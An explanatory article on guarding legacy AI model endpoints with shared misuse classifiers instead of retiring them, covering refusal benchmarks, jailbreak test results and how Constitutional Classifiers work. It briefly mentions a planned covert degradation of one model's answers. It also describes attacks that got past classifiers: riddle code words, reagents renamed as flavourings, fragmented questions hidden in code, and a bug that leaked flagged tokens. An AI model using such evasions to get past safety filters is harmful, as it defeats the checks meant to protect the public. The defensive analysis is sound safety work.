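# Putting Shared Misuse Classifiers on Older AI Models Instead of Retiring Them

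## Old model endpoints and the choice between retiring and guarding them

A hosted language model runs on servers that its developer controls. Customers reach it over the internet, either through a chat product such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets their own software send text to a named model and get text back. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each release several new models a year, but software written for an older model keeps calling it until somebody changes the code. A *legacy endpoint* is an address through which customers can still call an older model after newer ones have replaced it as the default. GPT-4o had reached that stage by early 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13 and make no change to the API for the time being.

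When an older model refuses harmful requests less reliably than its successors, its developer can retire it by switching off access. The developer can also keep it online and apply the filters, usage policies (the rules on what customers may do with a model) and account enforcement that protect the newer models. Adding those safeguards without retraining the model is a *retrofit*. How much a retrofit can achieve depends on where each safeguard acts as a request is processed.

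### The path of one request

For example, the owner of a homework app might pay for an older model through the API, and one of the app's users might ask how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The stages below combine what OpenAI and Anthropic each document, and neither company necessarily applies all of them to every model.

The account check comes first. Each request carries a key that identifies the app's owner, but the model's developer can't tell who the end user is unless the owner passes something on. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that owners attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a scrambled code that stays the same for each end user. It also advises owners to make people register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further.

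The input filter comes next and is usually a *classifier*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines safety classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect when a user asks the main model for a safeguarded task, or when the model produces a harmful output. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to two recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The checks also cover memory, files, web search results and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

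A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the system blocks or escalates requests that score above a *threshold* set by the developer. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests, but it also causes more *false refusals*, in which the system blocks a harmless request, such as a student's question about how yoghurt cultures grow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters placed before and after a model, reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. That is about 19 more refusals, too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the same rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them. The filters also use computing power, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces by running the classifier that needs more of it only on content already flagged.

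If the filter lets the bacterium question through, the model may still decline to answer because of *refusal training*, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. This is the only protection on the path that is inside the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. A model with weak refusal training may answer the question, and even one with strong refusal training may answer if the user has found a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past safeguards.

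The answer then has to pass an output filter. Chat models usually stream their answers, showing the text as they produce it, so a filter that works on finished text would run after the user had already seen it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company delays the stream for a user who may be violating its policies and runs additional checks first. The stream begins if the checks pass; otherwise, the request stops and the user sees no text.

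The developer can still use its log of past requests to act on conduct that no single request reveals. It does this through *account-level enforcement*, meaning warnings, limits and bans for a user or an organisation. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and if it continues past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI can also block a single safety identifier after a high-confidence violation, and currently cannot unblock one. Some customers have a zero data retention arrangement, which limits what the developer stores, and OpenAI describes its cybersecurity enforcement separately for organisations without this arrangement.

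### What can change after release

A released model's weights stay fixed. Customers call dated snapshots, such as the version of GPT-4o from August 6, 2024, because they want the behaviour they tested. A developer could train the old model further to refuse better, but that would produce a different model, which customers would have to test much as they would after migrating. Everything else that handles a request runs outside the weights. The developer can change these *external safeguards* at any time without changing the model.

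Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows that a model and its safety classifiers can be changed separately. On June 9, the company released the same underlying model as both products, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Fable 5 went to the public with safety classifiers, while Mythos 5 went to vetted security teams and operators of critical infrastructure with the cyber safeguards lifted. At launch, flagged requests to Fable 5 went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described its biology safeguards as sending flagged requests to Opus 5, which did not exist in June. The company had also planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, on requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry, which the programmer Simon Willison described on his weblog, it made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible for those requests.

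All of this happened on a new model, whose filters Anthropic designed alongside it. It shows that a developer can replace a model's safeguards without changing its weights, but not how well this works on a model from two years earlier. It is also unclear whether developers routinely extend their newest filters to older models. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Safety checks* had a section headed "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward". In late November the wording still referred to GPT-5, although the sample code beside it called a much newer model, so the text may be out of date. A GPT-4o customer could not tell from the section whether those classifiers screened GPT-4o traffic.

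### What a developer can do with an old endpoint

Retirement is the bluntest option because it cuts off every user. On the Claude API, a request to a retired model returns a "not found" error, and the person asking about the bacterium has to try a newer model, another company, or an openly downloadable model that no developer supervises. Ordinary customers also have to switch, and they need to test prompts, costs and response times on the replacement. When OpenAI retires a base model, customers also lose any fine-tuned versions they made by training it further on their own data.

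A retired model may also remain available to some customers. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to its own platforms. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service for Claude models set their own schedules, so a model retired on one platform can still be callable on another. OpenAI may let some developers provision dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Google has chosen a gentler form of retirement for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), calls to these models will go automatically to newer ones from December 1, 2026, so customers' code will keep working, but the answers, the delay and the bill will change.

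Guarding keeps the old model in service behind the shared filters. Misusers then have to get past the same classifiers as on a new model, but any request that gets through meets the old model's weaker refusals. Ordinary customers keep the behaviour they chose, but their requests can now fail in a new way. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that a check can slow a response and that the product may then withhold it. Customers with a legitimate request can narrow its scope and try again, though this may not work, or contact support if the blocks continue. Software built before such blocks existed may have no code for handling them.

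A developer can also send a flagged request to another model, which is called *rerouting*. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows how Opus 4.8 can answer a request that was blocked on Fable 5, with the switch made either on Anthropic's servers or in the customer's own software. That setup moves requests from a more capable model to a less capable one, because the concern is what the stronger model could contribute to an attack. A legacy endpoint would instead send them from the old model to a newer one that refuses more reliably. OpenAI has done something close to this with sensitive conversations on GPT-4o. The newer model refuses the misuse that the classifier catches, while ordinary customers flagged by mistake get an answer instead of an error, though from a model they did not choose.

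Access restrictions screen users instead of individual requests. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a programme that gives qualifying security professionals advanced cyber capabilities and classifiers that block less. Existing schemes like this loosen the filters on current models for approved customers. On a legacy endpoint, the same vetting would decide who could call the model at all, and anyone who failed it would lose access just as if the model had been retired. A milder restriction closes the endpoint only to new customers. In early 2026, Anthropic still defined a deprecated model as one that was closed to new customers but available to existing users. This would keep out someone who opened an account to misuse the model, but not someone who already had access or had stolen another user's key.

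A developer can easily combine these measures. For example, it might close an old model to new customers, filter the remaining traffic, reroute flagged requests and announce a retirement date for the following year.

### How retirement ordinarily happens

Most retirements have causes other than misuse. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models the company serves, and that it has to retire old ones to make room. The 2025 and 2026 notices in OpenAI's *Deprecations* mention declining usage, reliability and making it easier for developers to choose a model.

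OpenAI and Anthropic both announce a model's retirement before they carry it out. The announcement is called *deprecation*, and a deprecated model still works. OpenAI's schedule, as of November 18, 2026, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as of December 3, set the following minimum periods between deprecation and retirement.

| Developer and type of model | Minimum notice | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
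| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: October 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027 |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 cyber preview: November 5, 2026 to February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 |

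Anthropic has lately given little more than its minimum notice before retiring models. Claude Opus 3 had just over six months' notice in 2025, while Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60 days. The company also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, generally a year after release, so customers have some warning before the formal notice. A retired model could later be brought back, since Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

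OpenAI's minimums apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and OpenAI does not say what counts as such a concern. In August 2026, OpenAI also promised to give as much notice as reasonably possible in those cases, but it had removed that sentence by November. Anthropic states no comparable exception on its deprecation page, though it may still be able to cut a model off early.

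Short notice of a shutdown is, by itself, poor evidence that OpenAI is retiring a model for safety reasons. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, along with their "mini" versions, would shut down on January 14, 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is three months' notice where the policy promises six, and that OpenAI gave no reason. The policy's safety exception could explain the short notice, but OpenAI also gave only about three months' notice for tts-1, a model that reads text aloud and that nobody would suspect of weak refusals on bioweapons.

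A developer that decides to retire an old model still needs to guard it until it shuts down. Unless the developer invokes an exception, the model stays online for two to six months after the announcement, and misusers can see the shutdown date too.

### The comparison that matters

Someone who loses access to a retired model may well try the same developer's newer model next. Keeping the older model available with external safeguards is therefore an adequate alternative only if it protects against misuse about as well as the newer model with the same safeguards.

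"About as well" could refer to the difference between the two models' rates of harmful answers or to the ratio between them. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model complies and the filters miss it. Let $c$ be the share of harmful requests with which the model would comply, and $f$ the share of those that get past both filters. The rate of harmful answers reaching users is then $f \times c$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older model complies with 40% of harmful requests and the newer one with 10%, and that the filters miss 5%. Without filters, the rates differ by 30 percentage points. With filters, they are 2% and 0.5%, a difference of 1.5 points. The older model's rate is still four times the newer one's, and better filters won't change that ratio as long as $f$ is the same for both models.

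How much the difference between the two rates matters depends on the misuser. Somebody who tries once and gives up is unlikely to succeed against either model. A persistent attacker making independent attempts would need about 50 tries on average against the older model and about 200 against the newer one. Account-level enforcement matters a good deal, because a ban after the twentieth attempt would stop the attacker well short of either average.

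The assumption that $f$ is the same for both models may also not hold. A classifier trained on a newer model's answers may miss more of an older model's harmful answers, and a disguised prompt that gets past weak refusal training may also get past the classifier. For harms that the classifiers do not screen for, $f$ is 1, and the older model's own refusals are the only barrier at the time of the request. However, an older model often knows less, so its harmful answers may be less useful to the person who extracts them. The usual measure, the *attack success rate*, is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer under a stated grading rule. It reflects this difference only if the rule accounts for how useful the answer is.

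No published study appears to have run this full comparison with a developer's current filters on one of its older models. The evidence comes mostly from separate tests of refusals and filters on other models, so applying it to a legacy endpoint is an inference.

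## What an older model's own refusals fail to stop

When OpenAI releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's safety tests, and it often runs the same tests on earlier models. The results roughly show how $c$, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, has changed between models. This share has not fallen steadily. Older and newer models often score similarly on direct harmful requests, but the gap can be much wider when the request includes a jailbreak.

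### Harmful requests without a jailbreak

OpenAI's main test of this kind, Production Benchmarks, consists of difficult conversations modelled on real ones that its existing models handled badly, so error rates are much higher than in ordinary traffic. Another language model grades each answer against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of answers it does not mark as unsafe. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran the test on seven models without external safeguards. The table gives some of the results for five of them, all reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

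| Type of request | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers on violent wrongdoing 6.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.2. Compared with GPT-5.1, it improved most on hate and worsened most on gore. OpenAI judges that the GPT-5.6 models perform about as well as their predecessors except on gore. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol.

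Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI prints no sample sizes beside the scores, but every gore score matches a whole number of answers out of 65, and every extremism score matches a whole number out of 53, so those test sets are probably small. With 53 conversations, one answer moves the score by almost two percentage points. The same model's score can also change between system cards. GPT-5.5 scored 97.9% on violent wrongdoing in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and 94.0% in a later card, published less than three months afterwards. That change is bigger than any difference between neighbouring models in that row. OpenAI warns that it retests the latest version of each model and that results vary somewhat between runs.

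The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also brought mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the fast chat model that succeeded it. The newer model did significantly better on requests about violent and non-violent crime, but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation answers and judged them low in severity. The card's account of these tests does not specify whether any filters were running.

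OpenAI sometimes adds an external safeguard to make up for a newer model's weakness. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant without external safeguards, the model was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.3 Instant except on gore and disallowed sexual content. The company released it with an extra safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. A retrofit would likewise use an external safeguard to make up for an older model's weaknesses.

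A model's refusals can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The later version scored higher in 12 of 13 categories and slightly lower in the other, extremism. Its score on violent wrongdoing rose from 78.2% to 83.4%, though the largest gains were in mental health and emotional reliance, where OpenAI had concentrated its work. Seven weeks of training changed the scores more than several new model releases in the table did. A customer who stays on a dated snapshot does not get later changes to the model's refusals.

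### Requests with a jailbreak

For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and graded the answers against the same policies. On requests about non-violent crime, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 6.3% of the time and its successor, gpt-5-main, 6.6%, so the newer model was no harder to jailbreak. The rates were much lower for the reasoning models, at 1.5% for o3, which dates from April 2025, and 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking, which replaced it in August. On this test, whether a model reasoned before answering mattered more than whether it was new, and o3 was safer to serve than the newer gpt-5-main.

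OpenAI has since moved to harder tests. It assembled a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cyberattacks for Astra's evaluation, and ran them on Astra, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without their production safeguards. Astra refused more often than the other two. OpenAI says this is expected because the attacker models that wrote the prompts were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra also did better in a second test, where the attackers adapted to its answers over several turns and differed considerably from those used in its training.

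Testing older models on prompts built to defeat them exaggerates their general weakness. The results may be less misleading for an older model that is still in service, because misusers can also collect jailbreaks that work on it, and a fixed snapshot gets no further training to resist them.

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) reports a far larger gap. NBC tested a single jailbreak, whose text it withheld, on five OpenAI models, using questions about topics such as explosives, poisons and biological weapons.

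| Model | Released | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 49%, number of tests not given |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 93%, number of tests not given |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |

Twenty refusals do not prove that the jailbreak never works on GPT-5. A model that answered 14% of the time, still far below 93%, would have about a 5% chance of refusing 20 times in a row.

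The cause of the gap is less clear. NBC News did not report whether it used ChatGPT or the API, or which filters were active. OpenAI released GPT-5's reasoning model with additional safeguards for biology and chemistry, so some of those 20 refusals may have depended on more than the model's own training. The article also gives no formal rule for what counted as a harmful answer. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about bioweapons for NBC News. She found individual steps that appeared correct but thought the full instructions were unlikely to work.

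Age does not explain the other results. GPT-5-mini came out alongside GPT-5, but jailbreaks succeeded against it about half the time. The two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, are newer than o4-mini and resisted jailbreaks no better. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both scored about the same as o4-mini on standard disallowed requests and mostly higher on Production Benchmarks. Good scores on those tests evidently do not guarantee that a model will resist a jailbreak.

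A single jailbreak is a poor basis for ranking models' overall resistance to jailbreaks. The prompt that worked on o4-mini failed on the Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok models that NBC News tried. But when OpenAI separately compared models' trained-in safeguards, it found the Claude 4 models less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, instead measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally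 well.

The tests covered whole systems, so the 40-fold difference is not evidence that the earlier model had weaker refusal training. The institute credits recent progress to safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks. If monitoring accounts for much of the difference, adding it to an older model might provide some of the same protection.

The institute's results vary widely by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the institute's researcher Xander Davies, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.097$). It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. A model's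 release date is therefore a weak guide to how well it will resist attack, and a developer deciding what to do with an old endpoint would need to test that particular model.

### Requests that could be innocent

Newer training can also change what a model does when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request fully or to turn it down. This works badly for *dual-use* requests, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two questions that ask for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The older o3 answered one in full but refused the other because its wording was more suspicious.

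OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce *safe completions* instead, which means attending to what the answer would contain more than to what the user seems to intend. The model can answer fully, give general information without the operational details, or decline and suggest something safer. During training, each answer earns a reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but has a low $h$, perhaps 0.1, so it earns about 0.1. A partial answer with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ would earn 0.6, and the training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. (The numbers are invented.)

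Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, generated four answers to each and had a reasoning model grade them. The paper describes no external filters in the tests. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the refusal-trained model on openly malicious prompts. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although the extra failures were probably less serious.

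The same paper compares o3 with GPT-5's reasoning model, which gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often on dual-use prompts and 10 points more often on malicious ones. The two models differ in much more than safe-completion training, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of that training's effect.

The failures also became milder, which a count of unsafe answers alone would not show. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7% for GPT-5's reasoning model. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts and gave GPT-5 the lowest safety rating half as often as o3. In the controlled pair, that rating became a third less frequent.

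For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI asked 25 testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to plan attacks with o3 and gpt-5-thinking side by side, without knowing which was which. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time, which OpenAI attributes to how much detail the models gave and to safe completions. The older model, o3, seemed safer in about a third of comparisons.

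A filter that can only block an answer or let it through does not reproduce this behaviour. If o3 writes dangerous technical details and the output filter misses them, the user gets all of them. If the filter blocks the answer, the user gets nothing, not even the general answer that GPT-5 might have given, though rerouting the request to GPT-5 would recover that answer.

OpenAI has since trained Astra to refuse more often when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk. An older model could receive the same flag but would not have been trained to respond to it, so the developer itself would need to block or reroute that user's requests.

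### Misusers who can choose their model

According to the *weakest-endpoint argument*, a misuser who can choose among several models will pick the least protected one that is capable enough for the purpose. Better refusals on newer models therefore do little good while the less protected one remains available. OpenAI, for example, lets users retry prompts that trigger GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards on less capable models, to reduce the inconvenience for legitimate users. When NBC News ran its tests, ChatGPT also switched users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after they reached a usage limit, which was 10 messages in five hours for free accounts.

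Suppose a harmful request succeeds 20% of the time on an older endpoint and 1% of the time on a newer one, and a misuser makes ten independent attempts. These numbers are invented, and there are no filters unless the table lists them.

| How the misuser spends ten attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| All on the older endpoint | 89% |
| Five on each, not knowing which is weaker | 69% |
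| All on the newer endpoint, because the older one is retired | 10% |
| All on the older endpoint, behind filters that miss 5% | 10% |

Cutting the newer model's rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave the first row unchanged. A company-wide average would also hide the problem, because if 95% of harmful requests went to the newer endpoint, the average success rate would be just under 2%. A misuser who split the attempts without knowing which model is weaker would still have a 69% chance of success.

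In this example, the filters lower the older endpoint's success rate per misuse attempt to that of the newer one without filters. But with the same filters on both, each attempt would still be 20 times as likely to succeed on the older one. Bans also help less on a weak endpoint. Without filters, a misuser banned after three attempts would already have had a 49% chance of success on the older endpoint, compared with 3% on the newer one.

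The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. In the NBC News tests, the same jailbreak worked almost every time on some models and never on GPT-5, so repeating it on GPT-5 might achieve nothing. In that case, the important measure is how long it takes to find a jailbreak that works. If one company offered the UK institute's two systems as endpoints, a misuser with an hour would probably succeed only on the first.

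The argument also assumes that the older endpoint refuses harmful requests less reliably, which the system cards do not always support. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.2 to help with violent wrongdoing. The older model's lower capability may also limit the harm. At the rates above, someone seeking harmful help would no longer do better with the older endpoint if its harmful answers were less than a twentieth as likely to be usable as the newer one's.

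Finally, the capable model with the weakest refusals may be one that the developer cannot switch off. Retiring o4-mini in October 2025 would not have stopped a misuser who could download gpt-oss-120b, on which the same jailbreak worked about as often.

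## How shared classifiers screen requests and answers

On an endpoint the developer controls, a classifier can block a harmful answer even if the model generates one. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe a pair that screens for chemical weapons information, one checking requests and the other checking answers. Both work from text alone, so a developer could use the same pair with an old model and a new one.

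### Training a classifier from written rules

The researchers begin with a *constitution*, a list of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. For example, Anthropic says the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The chemical weapons constitution prohibits help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also prohibits help with getting around export controls and suppliers' checks. The list of permitted content is much longer.

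| Kind of content | Examples from the constitution | Label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Purifying a Schedule 1 chemical | Harmful |
| Ordinary chemistry | How manufacturers make soap, the chemistry of fireworks | Harmless |
| Other wrongdoing | Phishing scams, counterfeit money, assassination plots | Harmless |
| Everything else | Making a sandwich, ordering a product on Amazon | Harmless |

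This classifier is trained for only one task, so a phishing scam counts as harmless here and the classifier learns to let the request through. Something else has to stop it. Anthropic's more recent filters cover more areas, but their coverage is still limited. Bricken and colleagues list three areas in which the checks on Fable 5 block requests, including offensive cybersecurity.

The permitted list also helps the classifier catch harmful requests. When Sharma and colleagues left out the training examples based on the list, the classifiers became much less robust, even though the training data still included a general pool of harmless text. A classifier that can't distinguish a school chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe gives both a high score. To avoid blocking the lesson, the developer has to raise the threshold, which lets more weapons recipes through.

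The researchers next turn the rules into example conversations. They use a *helpful-only model*, which Anthropic trained to be useful but not to refuse, because an ordinary Claude model would decline to write many of the harmful examples. The helpful-only model writes requests for every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. It still occasionally refuses, so another language model removes any refusals, because a refusal labelled as harmful would mislead the classifier.

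Attackers often disguise their requests, so the researchers also vary the examples, a step they call *augmentation*. They translate and paraphrase the text, change the instructions that precede the conversation, add known jailbreak techniques and combine several of these changes. They alter harmless examples in the same ways, which keeps the classifier from simply learning that role-play means harm. Each example keeps its label because its meaning hasn't changed, so a question about soap is still labeled harmless when it is in French and inside a role-play.

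Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on the examples, along with harmless questions from contractors. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller and cheaper to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it would guard. They started from a version of Haiku that had not been trained to refuse requests, because refusal training can teach a broader definition of harm than the constitution's. For example, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous will continue to do so even where the constitution prohibits only some of it.

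### Reading the request

The input classifier receives the whole conversation so far inside a fixed template, with a question about whether anything in the conversation could help someone cause widespread harm with chemical weapons. The template ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was", and the classifier predicts the next word. The score is higher when "harmful" is more probable relative to "not". This makes good use of what a language model has already learned, because it was originally trained to predict the next word.

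Under the template, the classifier must also flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private language, whatever the topic, and any text it cannot interpret. These rules matter because the output classifier reads the answer without the request and might not recognise encoded instructions. They will also catch some innocent users, such as a puzzle writer who wants help with a cipher.

### Stopping an answer partway through

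The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, so it produces a new score after every *token*, a word or piece of a word. The system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. The researchers produce these scores by adding a *value head*, a small extra layer that turns the classifier's internal state into a number. The unfinished-sentence method was more accurate in their tests, but the value head made streaming simpler.

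During training, the classifier adjusts its weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that is larger when its predictions are worse. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate, after the first $T'$ tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, the binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong estimates. If the answer is harmful, the penalty is $-\log p$, which is about 0.1 for an estimate of 0.9 and 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1. If the answer is harmless, the penalty is $-\log(1-p)$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It limits overfitting,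 and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The loss sums a penalty over every token, but the label always describes the whole answer, so the classifier can reduce its loss only by predicting early how the answer will end. This is useful because the system can't take back a sentence once the user has seen it. For example, instructions for making a weapon might open with a list of ordinary glassware. The list alone wouldn't justify stopping the answer, but a classifier that predicts the rest might stop it before the first dangerous step.

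The drawback is that harmless openings can score too high. Suppose a share $q$ of the training answers with a particular opening turn out to be harmful. If the classifier gives that opening a score of $p$, the average penalty at that point is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p=q$. If half of those answers are harmful, the classifier learns to score the opening at 0.5, although nothing in it is dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, points out this problem and uses a different loss for its probes, small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations. Harmful answers are likely to be far more common in the training data than in real traffic, so a score of 0.5 shouldn't be read as an even chance that a real user is getting weapons advice.

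Training also has to reflect the fact that one high score ends the answer. If the scores run 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 and the threshold is 0.6, the user never sees the fourth part, and its low score makes no difference. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on the highest score so far. Doing this from the start made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. They began with the separate scores and moved gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training:

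$$p = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z$ is the value head's output, $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1.

An output classifier can stop an answer too late. The researchers cut off blocked answers at the token where the system would have stopped them, then had a language model check what the user would already have seen. The visible part was harmful in 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts. This count excludes attempts that the system failed to block at all.

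A bug in the software around a classifier can let flagged text through. During Anthropic's bug bounty, which paid people to attack a prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was an implementation error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A developer adding a classifier to an older model could make the same mistake, and would need to test the connection between them as well as the classifier.

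### Judging the answer together with the request

When separate classifiers screen requests and answers, the output classifier doesn't receive the request, so it can't interpret code words that only the request explains. Attackers learned to exploit this. In one example from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a user asks for help with a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer reads like poetry, but the clues in the request show that it describes how to make hydrochloric acid. Other attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings.

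Attackers also split a question into fragments, scattered them through a long piece of computer code, and told the model to reassemble the question. The input classifier did not flag the fragments, and the model could then disguise its answer to get past the output classifier.

Disguises that get past the filter can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. An attacker may therefore receive poorer instructions, though the difference between the two scores suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

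Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the request that produced it. It first checks the request alone, then checks the exchange again as each batch of answer tokens arrives. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that "how to use food flavorings" looks innocent by itself but is easier to recognise as harmful when read with a request that sets up the code words. Fragmented questions also become easier to spot once the model starts reassembling them, because the result often looks like ciphers that the classifier already blocks.

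The change needed no special training. The researchers gave their existing input classifier the answer as well as the request. In their tests, this more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it cost more to run because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

To reduce compute, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one, an arrangement called a *cascade*. The small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the large one, which decides what to block. The small classifier needs about a third as much compute, so if it uses 1 unit per exchange, the large one uses 3. Because the large one handles only a tenth of the traffic, it adds 0.3 units on average. The total is 1.3 units per exchange instead of 3, and the small classifier accounts for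 77% of it, which matches the share the researchers report.

False alarms from the small classifier matter little because each one only triggers a second check. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious, since the large classifier never receives it. If the small classifier flagged 98% of harmful exchanges and the large classifier caught 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 93%. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their test data.

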